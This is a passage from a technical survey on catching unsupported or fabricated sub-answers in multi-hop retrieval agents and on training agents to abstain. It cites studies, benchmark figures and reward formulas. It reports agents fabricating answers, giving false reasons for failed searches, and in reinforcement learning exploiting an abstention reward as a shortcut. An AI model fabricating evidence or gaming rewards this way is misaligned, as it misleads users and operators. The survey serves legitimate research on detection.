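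The best predictions for Search-R1 had a correlation of 0.438 with the measured scores and explained about 19% of the variation. Untrained signals alone, such as score statistics and the similarity between successive steps, gave correlations between 0.34 and 0.36. Stopping Search-R1 when the predictions looked favourable cut searches by about 11% and kept about 98% of the answer quality.

Predicted answer quality is a poor test for missing evidence because answers from memory also count towards it. On HotpotQA, Search-R1 scored 0.28 before its first search and 0.55 at the end, so it could get about half of its final score without any documents. Tian and colleagues used the predictions only to stop runs that already seemed to have a good answer. When the predicted quality stayed low, the agent continued as usual.

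### Sufficient context

A more direct test of the evidence is whether the retrieved text is enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) named and defined this idea. A question $Q$ with retrieved text $C$ has sufficient context if and only if some answer $A'$ is plausible given the information in $C$. "Plausible" means the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about a birthplace.

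A program can judge sufficiency before the agent has written anything, because sufficiency depends only on the question and the text, whereas support, as defined at the start, concerns a particular answer. The program also doesn't need to know the right answer. Text can be sufficient even if it is wrong. For example, a biography that mistakenly says Hanna Kvitt studied at Norrhaven is sufficient context for the question of where she studied.

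For multi-hop questions, the text has to contain the links between the facts as well as the facts themselves. In an example from Joren and colleagues, a passage that says Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't show where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if other passages say that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

Their judge is prompted to list the step-by-step questions behind the main one, answer each, and only then decide whether the context is sufficient. With one worked example in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93.0% of 115 test items.

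This figure may not hold for long chains. The test items include some multi-hop questions, but none from MuSiQue or HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, the judge rated the context insufficient for 55.4% of questions, even though Joren and colleagues used the version in which every question is supposed to include the paragraphs it needs. They cut the text at 6,000 tokens (word pieces), but raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference. Some of the contexts may really be missing a link in the chain. The judge may also be rejecting complete chains, as GPT-4o did when Yun and Kim gave it full sets of sub-answers.

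Joren and colleagues advise against always abstaining when the context is insufficient, because the models they tested answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of those answers came from memory, and others were lucky guesses or combined memory with a partly useful passage. They trained a small classifier on the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence, and let the system answer when the combined score was high enough. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of the system's answers that were correct by up to 10%, though it made no difference on some collections. The combination suits an operator who accepts answers from memory, but under the evidence-only rule the system should answer only when the context is labelled sufficient.

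### Searching again for the missing piece

A judge that can identify the missing fact can also help the agent find it. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, describe a Google product that does this with a component called the Sufficient Context Agent. In one example, a user asks for the specifications of the server used in a project. A single search would find only the server's ID in the project documents, so the system has to look up that ID in another database.

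Their main example is a doctor who asks about a patient's discharge medications, diet and allergic reactions:

1. A planning component decides which records to search, and another splits the request into simple queries.
2. The first round of searches finds the medications and the diet but nothing about allergies.
3. The Sufficient Context Agent compares the request with the retrieved passages and a rough draft of the answer. It reports that the allergy information is missing and suggests searching for "rashes" or "adverse events".
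4. The system runs the new searches and finds the information.
5. The Sufficient Context Agent checks again, and the system writes its answer.

The component differs from the triggers above mainly in that it gives feedback, while they signal only that a search failed. It also reads a draft, so it overlaps with methods that check an answer after the agent has written it.

Google tested the system on FramesQA, a set of 824 questions that often need several documents. It answered 90.1% correctly even when it had to choose between the right document collection and three irrelevant ones. Rashtchian and Juan report accuracy gains of up to 34% over standard retrieval, but the system also plans, rewrites queries and searches repeatedly, and they don't report how much of the gain comes from the sufficiency check. Every question can be answered from the documents, so the test doesn't show what the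 system does when the information it needs is absent, for example when a patient's record never mentions allergies.

A detector can report only that the searches so far have failed. To prove that a passage is what Wei and colleagues call "unreachable", it would have to rule out every query the agent could have tried, which is impossible in practice. The designer therefore has to set a limit on searching, after which the agent leaves the hop unanswered.

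## How can unsupported sub-answers be flagged once they are written?

A program can flag many unsupported sub-answers by comparing them with the text the search returned. Simple string matching catches most names that appear in no passage, whether the agent recalled or invented them. Names copied from an irrelevant passage are harder to catch, because a second model has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. The method that takes the least work is to have the agent declare whether each search succeeded. This worked very well in a test on private records, but that test included no facts a model could recall.

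### A status line

The status line that Sethi and colleagues added to their prompt cut dishonest replies to under 1%. It also lets operators use a program to check for "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" and then label the answer or hold it back. The line adds only a few words of output and works however the model phrases its refusals.

In four sets of results, the judging model labelled 99.69% to 99.89% of replies that declared a failure as honest reports. Of the replies that left out the declaration, 45.8% to 49.1% were fabrications, so a program should treat a missing declaration as a warning. A correct declaration doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reply is true, since Sethi and colleagues saw some replies that declared the failure and then gave a false reason for it.

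Every tool call in this test failed, so the results can't show how often an agent would declare a failure after a successful search. The records were also fictional, so the model couldn't answer from memory, but it may remember where Hanna Kvitt studied. It might write "FAILED" and then name the school, which would usefully mark the answer as unsupported, or it might write "OK" because it is confident in the answer.

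*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) provides some evidence on public facts. Three small models answered questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA using five supplied passages. For each reply, the models had to fill in a form with a field for their decision, either "answer" or "abstain". The basic prompt told them to use only the passages but not when to abstain. When no passage contained the answer, they answered at most 3.6% of the questions in five of the six combinations of model and question collection. The exception was Phi-4-mini on Natural Questions, which answered 26.7%.

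This fits the idea that models decline to answer more readily when the output format gives them a way to. However, the three models could recall few of the answers (12.0% closed-book, on the questions where Setiawan reports that figure), so the result is weak evidence about a model like Claude Opus 5.5.

A status line is also unlikely to catch a misread passage, because the agent would still report the search as successful. And a multi-hop agent would need one line per search, since a single "OK" at the end could hide a failed hop.

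### "Unknown" and a citation at each hop

The system from Shi and colleagues that writes its hops as a computer program gives each hop a status. A separate model call answers each sub-question, with only that sub-question and its passages as input. The prompt requires the model to use only those passages, cite each one it uses by number, and write "unknown" if they don't support an answer. An "unknown" triggers the wider search with ten passages, which happened on about 20% of questions in a sample of 100 from HotpotQA.

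In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the question is which Mexican Formula One driver has reached the podium besides the Force India driver born in 1990. The search for the Force India driver first gave "unknown". When the search was widened to ten passages, the model answered "Pedro Rodríguez and Sergio Pérez", and the system then gave the right final answer, Rodríguez. Shi and colleagues present this as a success, but the wider search had replaced "unknown" with a partly wrong sub-answer, since Rodríguez died in 1971, decades before Force India existed.

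In another run, the program ignored a correct "unknown". The question asked for the 2001 population of the city where Kirton End is located. The system couldn't find the city, so it stored "unknown" as the sub-answer. The next hop then searched for "Population of unknown in the 2001 census" and returned 12,790 instead of the expected 35,124. Shi and colleagues suggest that the program should switch to a fallback when a sub-answer is "unknown". Without such a rule, the agent can record that a hop failed and still give a confident final answer.

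Correct sub-answers don't guarantee a correct final answer. In one run, the system correctly established that Henry Roth was not from England and that Robert Erskine Childers was. The last model call was then asked which of the two was from England, and it answered "Neither". Checking each hop separately won't catch this kind of mistake, but it is easy to find in a record of the hops.

The citations need checking too, but the published algorithm looks only for "unknown" and similar phrases. Wallat and colleagues tested how easily a citation can shift by taking a statement for which a model had cited one document, adding it to a different document, and running the model again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

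They take this as a sign that the model settles on an answer first and then looks for matching text. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the altered document did contain the statement, and a model that had read it carefully might also cite it.

Training an agent to search doesn't seem to help. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared Search-R1 and two similar agents with the model they were all trained from and found no measurable change in how often they added citations after the fact. Their training rewarded correct answers, so they weren't penalized for citing the wrong passage.

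### Checks in code

A program can look for the stated value in the tool outputs without using a model at all. Kaynar and colleagues built such checks into what they call a Monitor. Their agents work with tables, files and calculations, where much of the output is structured. When an agent submits its answer, the Monitor can do the following:

1. If the answer is a total, average or count, it recomputes the figure from the rows that the tools returned and objects if the two differ.
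2. It extracts the main values from the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool output.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, it has the agent restate the result.
4. For the remaining cases, a second model checks whether the agent has answered a different question.

An objection goes back to the agent, which may revise its answer once. This matters because some objections are wrong. An early version of the Monitor worked by prompting a model to say whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to right ones.

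The later version reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the fourth check, the figures were 13.4% and 54.7%. The final checks account for only part of the improvement, because once an error has appeared in a run, the Monitor also has Claude Sonnet 4.6 review each step and advise the agent. This supervision averaged 6.4 model calls per run and makes up most of the Monitor's cost.

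The Monitor helped least with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the fourth check, fabrication didn't fall at all. In the earlier example of the half-read table, recomputing the revenue from the same rows gives the same wrong total of $32,000. The Monitor also starts supervising only after an error, and truncated data doesn't produce one. The Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault.

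The same idea works for document search. If an agent answers that Kvitt studied at the Delmouth School of Architecture, a program can search the retrieved passages for "Delmouth" and flag the answer if the name is missing. The index-hole results give a rough idea of what this would catch. No passage that agents saw in those runs contained an accepted answer, so the search would flag essentially every right answer that came from memory. But 65% of the wrong answers copied text from an irrelevant passage, so the search would flag at most about 35% of the wrong answers.

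A text search would therefore be much better at catching correct answers recalled from memory, which break the evidence-only rule, than at removing errors. It also works poorly for short or common answers such as "yes" or "1926", which may appear in a passage by chance, and it may raise a false alarm when a name is spelled differently.

### Entailment checks

To catch a name taken from the wrong passage, a program has to check what the passage says about that name. Natural language inference (NLI) models do this by estimating whether one text entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither. They are usually much smaller than the model that wrote the answer, so running one on every claim takes fairly little compute.

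Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, split each question into sub-questions and compared each sub-answer $a$ with each retrieved passage $c$:

$$\text{score}(a, c) = P(\text{entails}) - P(\text{contradicts}).$$

A score near 1 means the passage supports the sub-answer, and a score near −1 means the passage contradicts it. The sub-answer's final score is its highest across all passages.

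In one of the paper's examples, the question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, a college football game, went on to win the Heisman Trophy. The first sub-question is which Oklahoma player took part in the game. The search found a passage with a similarity score of 0.82, high enough to pass a check based on similarity, and the model answered "Billy Vessels". Vessels is the right answer to the full question, but the best entailment score was 0.00, so by this measure no single passage showed that he played in that game.

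In the library example, suppose a retrieved passage reads: "Emil Sorde, who designed the neighbouring town's library, trained at the Halvik Institute." The agent misreads it and answers that Kvitt trained there. A text search finds "Halvik Institute" in the passage and accepts the answer. An entailment check should reject "Hanna Kvitt trained at the Halvik Institute", because the passage is about somebody else. But the passage seems to support "The architect trained at the Halvik Institute", so the program has to replace words like "the architect" with names before it checks a claim.

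Another problem with taking the best score from a single passage is that the check reads passages one at a time, so it would wrongly flag a sub-answer whose support is spread over two.

### Audits of whole runs

An auditor who checks only the final reply can miss a mistake at an earlier hop, such as wrongly naming Sorde as the architect of the Ostrey library. To find such mistakes, the auditor has to read the whole run.

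Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, audited six research agents, which search the web at length and write a report. Language models split the text of each run into single claims and kept track of the citations. The audit then had two rounds:

1. It compared each claim in the final report with the documents cited for it, and each claim in the agent's earlier summaries with everything retrieved so far. An NLI model made the first judgment, and a larger language model could take over from it.
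2. It checked the unsupported claims again. If a claim had a citation, the audit searched all the retrieved documents. A claim with support elsewhere counted as misattributed, and one without any support counted as fabricated. For a claim in an earlier summary, the audit checked whether it agreed with claims that had already passed.

"Fabricated" here means that nothing in the recorded run supports the claim, so it includes true claims from memory. The results are percentages of all claims:

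| Agent | Fabricated | Misattributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 22.0 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 22.1 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 22.8 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 32.0 |

About half of the flagged claims had support somewhere in the run, so their citations should be corrected rather than the claims removed. Checking only the cited document can't distinguish these claims from ones with no support anywhere in the run.

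These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the 100 tasks because two other agents had made many errors on them, and altered the other 25 to make them unanswerable. They also reconstructed most of the runs from what the companies' websites displayed, so the audit could mark a supported claim as fabricated if the agent had read a page that the website didn't show. The claim-checking component was right on 95.2% of items in one standard fact-checking test and 87.3% in another, so some labels will also be wrong.

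Zhan and colleagues also looked for planned steps that built on an earlier false or unsupported claim. These made up only 0.2% to 1.8% of all steps in the five agents whose plans were visible. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to later ones came in the first third of the run. This is a reason to check each hop before the next one starts.

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 2,790 runs of agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They divided each run into segments, such as one attempt to find a source. Two language models flagged segments that seemed to contain errors, and human experts confirmed or corrected the flags. A segment counted as an error only if the agent relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgment and this affected its path to the answer, so failed searches and tentative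 guesses didn't count.

By this standard, 67.7% of the runs contained an error, as did 36.9% of the runs with a correct final answer. Some of the errors in this second group are probably unsupported sub-answers that happened to be right, but the category also includes other mistakes, such as ignoring a condition in the question.

The seven experts each spent over 300 hours on this work, so Wang and colleagues built an automatic auditor called DRIFT. It first lists the claims the agent makes, noting where each one appears and which later segments use it. It then rates the support for each important claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting, and marks the segments where the agent relied on a poorly supported claim.

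For the mistaken run in the library example, the list would include "Sorde designed the Ostrey library". This claim has no support, and the agent first relies on it when it searches for Sorde's education. Briefly mentioning Sorde as a candidate would not be an error.

Wang and colleagues tested DRIFT on 1,000 of the runs with errors. The F1 score combines the share of marked segments that really are errors with the share of errors that the auditor finds. "First error" is how often the auditor correctly identified the earliest one. All figures are percentages:

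| Auditing model | F1, simple prompt | F1, DRIFT | First error, simple prompt | First error, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 50.5 | 10.3 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 14.9 | 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 54.9 | 11.3 | 24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 48.4 | 15.7 | 19.9 |

DRIFT is a clear improvement, but it still misses the first error in at least three runs out of four. On the 400 hardest runs, the best result was 12.0%. An automatic audit can help a person decide which runs to read, but it isn't reliable enough to show where a chain first lost its support.

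### Comparison with a closed-book answer

These checks compare the answer with evidence or rely on the agent's own report. Another approach is to ask the model the same sub-question without any documents and compare the two answers. This takes one extra model call per hop, but the result is easy to misread.

If a sub-answer matches the agent's closed-book answer, the agent may have recalled it, or it may have read a fact it already knew. Suppose an agent read 80 of its 100 sub-answers in passages and recalled the other 20. If its closed-book answers match half of the ones it read and all of the ones it recalled, there are 60 matches but only 20 came from memory, so treating every match as recall would be wrong two times out of three. A stronger test is to change the fact in the passage and see whether the answer changes, as Abbas and colleagues did, but this works only if a passage contains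 the fact.

Setiawan instead used the comparison to catch misleading passages. For this test, a program replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one and added four passages without the answer. The models answered 41.6% of these questions even when the prompt told them to abstain if the passages weren't sufficient. Many of the wrong answers had support in this report's sense, because the altered passage stated them.

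Setiawan then tested two checks that use a closed-book answer. Both ignore it if the model abstains or reports confidence below 50 out of 100. The first abstains if the closed-book answer differs from the answer based on the passages. The second uses an NLI model and abstains if any passage contradicts the closed-book answer. All figures are percentages, averaged over three models and two collections:

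| Check | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with good passages | Right answers lost with good passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 41.6 | 79.3 | 0 (baseline) |
| Compare the two answers | 13.3 | 33.4 | 49.8 |
| Compare passages with the closed-book answer | 14.0 | 54.7 | 31.0 |

The last column counts questions the model had answered correctly with the prompt alone. The first check loses half of these questions, partly because the model's memory is often wrong and partly because two correct answers can have different wording. The second loses fewer, but it accepts a mistaken passage when the model's closed-book answer contains the same mistake, because the two agree. Setiawan presents both as diagnostic tools and doesn't recommend deploying them.

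Neither check is designed to catch recall. If the agent recalls "Delmouth" after a failed search, the closed-book answer will probably be "Delmouth" too. The first check then treats the match as confirmation, and the second finds no error because no passage contradicts the answer.

Elchafei and colleagues compared three answers to each sub-question: one based only on the retrieved passages, one that could also use memory, and one from memory alone. They label a sub-question "overridden" if the search found relevant evidence and the passages-only answer failed, but at least one of the other answers succeeded. On HotpotQA, 42.3% of sub-questions were overridden, while the search found nothing relevant for 5.8%. They conclude that models ignoring good evidence is a much bigger problem than failed searches.

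The labels don't justify such a strong conclusion. Both sub-questions in the Billy Vessels example are labeled as overridden, yet the passages-only answer was "NO_ANSWER" for both, and the best entailment scores were 0.00 and 0.103. The passages were on the right topic but may not have contained the facts. If so, the model filled a gap from memory rather than ignoring evidence. An unknown share of the 42.3% may therefore be cases where the search returned passages that looked relevant but lacked the answer.

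### Signals inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can examine that activity for signs that a sub-answer came from memory. Most commercial models return only text, so outside users can't use this method.

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) aims to detect whether retrieved text was in the model's training data by running the model with and without that text. It compares the meaning of the answers, the probabilities of the next word, and how the model's internal activity changes from layer to layer. Training on a text makes it possible for the model to answer from memory, but doesn't show that it did so in a particular answer. According to the paper, the method does not verify the source of individual answers.

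RAGLens, from *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), uses sparse autoencoders, as Ferrando and colleagues did, but is closer to what is needed because it looks for signs that an answer is inconsistent with the retrieved text. Its labels depend on whether the text supports the answer, so an answer recalled from memory would count as consistent if it also appears in a passage. That is acceptable to an operator who only wants readers to be able to check the answer, but a researcher couldn't use it to determine whether the model relied on its memory or the passage.

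An internal signal may also fail to carry over to new tasks. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, studied models whose memory conflicted with the supplied text. They varied how authoritative the text appeared and found directions in the models' activity that affected whether a model followed the text or its memory. Swapping the activity along these directions closed 57% of the difference between high and low authority when they had learned the direction on the same task, but only 9% when they had learned it on another. They tested whether they could change a model's choice, not whether they could detect it, but the result is a reason to test any internal detector on the kind of questions it will be used on.

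### A record for each hop

Most of these checks need the same information about each hop. For the library question, a record of the honest reply would look like this:

| Field | Hop 1 | Hop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-question | Who designed the Ostrey town library? | Where did Hanna Kvitt study? |
| Query | "Ostrey town library designer" | "Hanna Kvitt architect education" |
| Supporting passage | "Hanna Kvitt drew the plans for the library in 1926." | None |
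| Sub-answer | Hanna Kvitt | Unknown |
| Status | Supported | Not found |

The program should copy the query and passage from the search log so that the agent can't alter them. It should also run a check and set the status itself. The agent's own "OK" or "FAILED" can go in a separate field, and a disagreement between the two statuses would be a reason to look more closely.

Now suppose that the agent names a school at hop 2. It might recall Delmouth, invent Norrhaven, or take the Halvik Institute from the passage about Sorde. Only the last name appears in a retrieved passage. Based on how each method works, this is what it should catch:

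| Method | Recalled: Delmouth | Invented: Norrhaven | Misread: Halvik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status line | If the agent admits the failure | If the agent admits the failure | Unlikely |
| "Unknown" at each hop | No, because the agent gave a name | No, because the agent gave a name | No, because the agent gave a name |
| Text search for the name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Entailment check | Yes | Yes | Usually, if the claim names Kvitt |
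| Audit of the whole run | Often | Often | Often |
| Closed-book comparison | No, because the answers match | Only if the model confidently gives another name | Only if the model confidently gives another name |
| Internal signals | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

It makes sense to run the text search first and use the entailment check only on the names it finds. Together they should catch most cases of all three kinds, with much less work than a full audit. The program also has to carry each hop's support status forward. If hop 1 had named Sorde without support, the record should mark the answer to hop 2 as dependent on an unsupported hop.

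## Can agents be trained to leave a hop unanswered?

Training can make small models abstain when the retrieved passages contain no support, but researchers have not yet shown that it can make a model reliably leave a single hop unanswered. In the clearest test, training cut unsupported answers from 100% to 0% when every supporting document was missing. The same model still answered 83.07% of questions when one supporting document remained and the rest were missing. Another approach rewards a search agent for abstaining on questions it is likely to get wrong. This removed about a third of the agent's wrong answers with little downside, but the agent's decision to abstain depends mainly on its chance of being right, not on whether the answer has support.

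### Training with and without support

Li and colleagues call their method Regime Boundary Alignment. It trains a model on three versions of each question, with the same correct answer but different passages. For the library question, the versions might look like this:

| Passages | Example | Target reply |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting documents | The local history page and Kvitt's biography | "Delmouth School of Architecture" |
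| Supporting documents and distractors | The same two, plus passages about a footballer called Kvitt and a neighbouring town's library | "Delmouth School of Architecture" |
| Distractors only | The footballer and the neighbouring library | "Insufficient information." |

Distractors are passages that relate to the question but don't support the right answer. The middle version trains the model to answer despite a misleading passage if the supporting evidence is still there.

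Let $C^+$, $C^{\pm}$ and $C^0$ be the three sets of passages, in the order of the table. Let $g$ be the correct answer, $a_0$ the abstention, and $\ell(a; C)$ the negative log probability that the model writes the whole reply $a$ after reading $C$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(g; C^+) + \ell(g; C^{\pm}) + 0.5\,\ell(a_0; C^0).$$

Without the last term, this is ordinary training on answers, and Li and colleagues prove that such training doesn't determine how a model behaves on the third version. The first two terms don't involve $C^0$, so two models that behave identically on the first two versions have the same loss, even if one always abstains on the third and the other always guesses. In practice, the models trained on answers alone answered every question in the third version. For most of these questions, Qwen3-8B gave the correct answer a higher probability than the abstention.

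Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,147 of these triplets and tested it on 863 other questions from three multi-hop collections and TriviaQA. The figures are percentages, averaged over the four collections:

| Training | Right with support | Answered without support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | 100.00 |
| None, but the prompt tells the model to abstain | 30.06 | 33.15 |
| Answers only | 66.13 | 100.00 |
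| Abstentions only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All three versions, with unrelated distractors in the third | 65.62 | 66.58 |
| All three versions | 66.13 | 0.00 |

The first column uses exact match, so the untrained model's 2.85% probably reflects the form of its replies more than its ability to read. On supported questions, the full method was about as accurate as answer-only training, scoring 0.58 points lower in a paired comparison (95% interval from a loss of 1.84 to a gain of 0.67). It also produced almost no false refusals. The result was the same for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which gave no unsupported answers and had accuracy within 0.2 points of answer-only training.

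The choice of distractors matters a lot. When the third version used a random document from another question, the model seems to have learned to refuse mainly when the passages were obviously off topic. A failed search usually returns passages closer to the question. On TriviaQA, where memorised answers are probably also why the prompt to abstain failed, this model still answered 99.22% of the unsupported questions. The full method reached 0% there too, which suggests that training can stop a model from giving an answer it remembers.

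The training passages came from BM25, but the model also abstained when dense retrieval missed the supporting passages, answering only 0.10% of those questions. The abstention it learned was therefore not specific to BM25.

### When one supporting document remains

The most important result for multi-hop questions comes from a partial-evidence test. Li and colleagues took 256 examples from each of the three multi-hop collections, kept one supporting document and removed the rest of the chain. The model trained with the full method still answered 83.07% of these questions, compared with 100% after answer-only training, so the method helped only a little.

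This happens in the library example, where the agent has the page that names Hanna Kvitt but nothing about her education. A model that abstains only when every supporting document is missing would still name a school.

The argument about the third case also explains this failure. None of the three training versions contains partial support, so the loss doesn't determine how the model should handle it. The model may have learned to check for any supporting document instead of a complete chain.

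The 83.07% counts every reply that isn't an abstention, whether right or wrong. If the remaining document covers the last hop, a model can sometimes skip the missing hop and still be right, as Trivedi and colleagues warned. But the model also answered between 76.50% and 99.30% of the time when contexts were insufficient in other ways, including ones that used negation.

One possible remedy is to add incomplete chains, such as those in MuSiQue-Full, to the training data, with abstention as the target. Another is to use the trained model on one hop at a time, as Shi and colleagues' system does when it answers each sub-question from its own passages. If Kvitt's biography is missing, the second sub-question has no support, and this training handles that case well. The system could then keep "Hanna Kvitt" as the answer to the first hop, which a single "Insufficient information." for the whole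 question would omit. Li and colleagues tested neither remedy.

### Why a reward for abstaining can backfire

The model in those tests reads a fixed set of passages and can't search. Developers usually train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores complete runs and training makes the better ones more likely. If only correct answers earn a reward, this training tends to stop agents from abstaining. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained this way. On 80 multi-hop questions, accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25%, while the share of "I don't know" replies fell from 18.75% to 3.65%. The test is small, but because both agents came from the same model, it is more direct evidence than Search-R1's failure to abstain that this reward encourages guessing.

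Giving an agent a fixed reward for abstaining can teach it to abstain on nearly every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, compared with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Qwen2.5-7B, trained from scratch with these rewards, abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to abstaining being much easier than searching. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), probably makes it worse. GRPO runs the agent several times on each question (16 times here), subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward and divides the result by the spread within the group. If 15 runs give wrong answers and one abstains, the abstention gets the same score after the division as a right answer would have, even though its reward was only 0.05. An agent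 that still fails often can therefore learn to abstain before it learns to search.

Zhang and colleagues prevented the collapse by first training the model to imitate 5,000 successful runs by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. With a fixed reward of 0.2, the agent then abstained on 23.9% of questions, compared with 92.1% when trained from scratch with the same reward.

The effect of adding unanswerable questions to the training data was no more predictable. When they made up 30% of the data, the agent trained from scratch abstained on 52.2% of the test questions, while the agent with a warm start abstained on 1.8%.

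Liu and colleagues had similar trouble with a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", even though they gave it only when no run on a question was right. The model used the reply as a shortcut, and its accuracy improved more slowly. To prevent this, they withhold the reward early in training unless "I don't know" replies fall below 5%. Later, they also withhold it on questions where the runs give many different answers, which they take as a sign that the agent is still exploring.

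### A reward that depends on the question

Zhang and colleagues' own method, abstention-aware reinforcement learning, sets the reward separately for each question. Before this training, they estimate the probability $p$ that an agent that doesn't abstain gets the question right. During training, the outcome of a run earns

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong,} \\ 1 - p^{\gamma} - P & \text{if the agent abstains.} \end{cases}$$

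The "courage" factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value makes abstaining less attractive. The correction $P$ depends on how often the agent has been abstaining.

Leaving $P$ aside, an answer earns $p$ on average and an abstention earns $1 - p^{\gamma}$, so answering pays when

$$p + p^{\gamma} > 1.$$

Answering has a higher average reward than abstaining only if $p$, the agent's chance of being right, exceeds 0.5 at $\gamma = 1$, or about 0.245 at $\gamma = 0.2$, the setting that Zhang and colleagues prefer. At $\gamma = 0.2$, an agent with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.37 by abstaining and 0.10 by answering. With a 30% chance, it averages 0.21 by abstaining and 0.30 by answering.

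A right answer earns 1, so the average reward for answering is $p$. Zhang and colleagues instead use $p^{\gamma}$ when they explain the balance, comparing it with $1 - p^{\gamma}$. That comparison would put the threshold at about 0.03 for $\gamma = 0.2$, and the agent should then never abstain, because they never let $p$ fall below 0.05 in the formula.

The threshold can't go above 0.5, because $\gamma$ can't exceed 1. Under the earlier scoring rule, $\gamma = 1$ suits a user who deducts as much for a wrong answer as they award for a right one ($c = 1$), and $\gamma = 0.2$ suits one who deducts a third as much. Without the correction, no permitted setting reaches the 80% threshold that applies when a wrong answer loses four points.

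The correction counters runaway abstention. The program calculates an expected abstention rate, which is the average of $1 - p^{\gamma}$ over the current batch of questions, and compares it with the actual rate. If the agent abstains more often than expected, the reward for abstaining falls towards −1, which it reaches when every run abstains. If the agent abstains less often than expected, the reward rises towards 1. Suppose the expected rate is 20%, the actual rate is 60% and the base reward is 0.2. The actual rate is halfway from 20% to 100%, so the reward moves halfway from 0.2 to −1 and becomes −0.4.

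### What the agent gained and lost

With a warm start and $\gamma = 0.2$, precision rose from 0.559 to 0.662, and accuracy fell from 0.552 to 0.529. Precision is the share of attempted answers that are right, while accuracy counts every question. The next table converts the results to percentages and adds scores per 100 questions, calculated with the earlier scoring rule:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 4 |
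|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 | +11.6 | −119.2 |
| Set by question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 | +25.0 | −58.7 |
| Set by question, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 15.9 | +29.9 | −17.8 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 13.3 | +29.3 | −10.6 |

Zhang and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.2$ because it best balances precision and accuracy on a combined measure. By the scores here, $\gamma = 1$ is better even at $c = 1$. At $c = 4$, the fixed reward does better than either, and an agent that always abstained would beat all four with a score of 0. Setting the reward by question helps mainly by preventing many wrong answers while giving up few right ones. Training from scratch also works with this reward, whereas it collapsed with the fixed rewards.

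Results differed widely between the three collections. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the agent abstained on 34.1% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, and its accuracy there fell from 59.1% to 50.8%. On MuSiQue, the hardest collection and the one where it most needed to abstain, it abstained on only 13.7% of questions and answered 46.8% wrongly. It abstained less often only on HotpotQA, where it was right much more often.

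The training data may have contributed. Zhang and colleagues dropped questions that the agent failed on every trial run, because GRPO gets no learning signal when all runs earn the same reward. This also removed the questions on which the agent most clearly should have abstained.

In one published run, the agent left a hop unanswered in the way a user would want. The question was how many miles of highways there are in the city where the Yongle emperor greeted the person to whom an edict was addressed. The agent identified the person as a Tibetan lama and the city as Nanjing, but the article on Nanjing was missing the figure and read "there are of highways". The agent considered calculating a total from the highway density but decided against it. It replied "not enough information" and explained, with citations, that it had identified the city but found no total length. The expected answer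 was 140 miles. This is one selected example, and the scores don't measure how often an abstention names the right missing hop.

### Missing support and likely error

The two methods teach different rules:

| | Regime Boundary Alignment | Abstention-aware reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What it trains | A model that reads supplied passages | An agent that runs its own searches |
| When it should abstain | The passages don't support the answer | The agent is too likely to be wrong |
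| A right answer from memory | Wrong when support is missing | Earns the full reward for a right answer |
| What the developer needs | Labelled supporting documents | An estimate of success on each question |
| Main weakness in tests | Answers when part of the chain remains | Still answers many hard questions wrongly |

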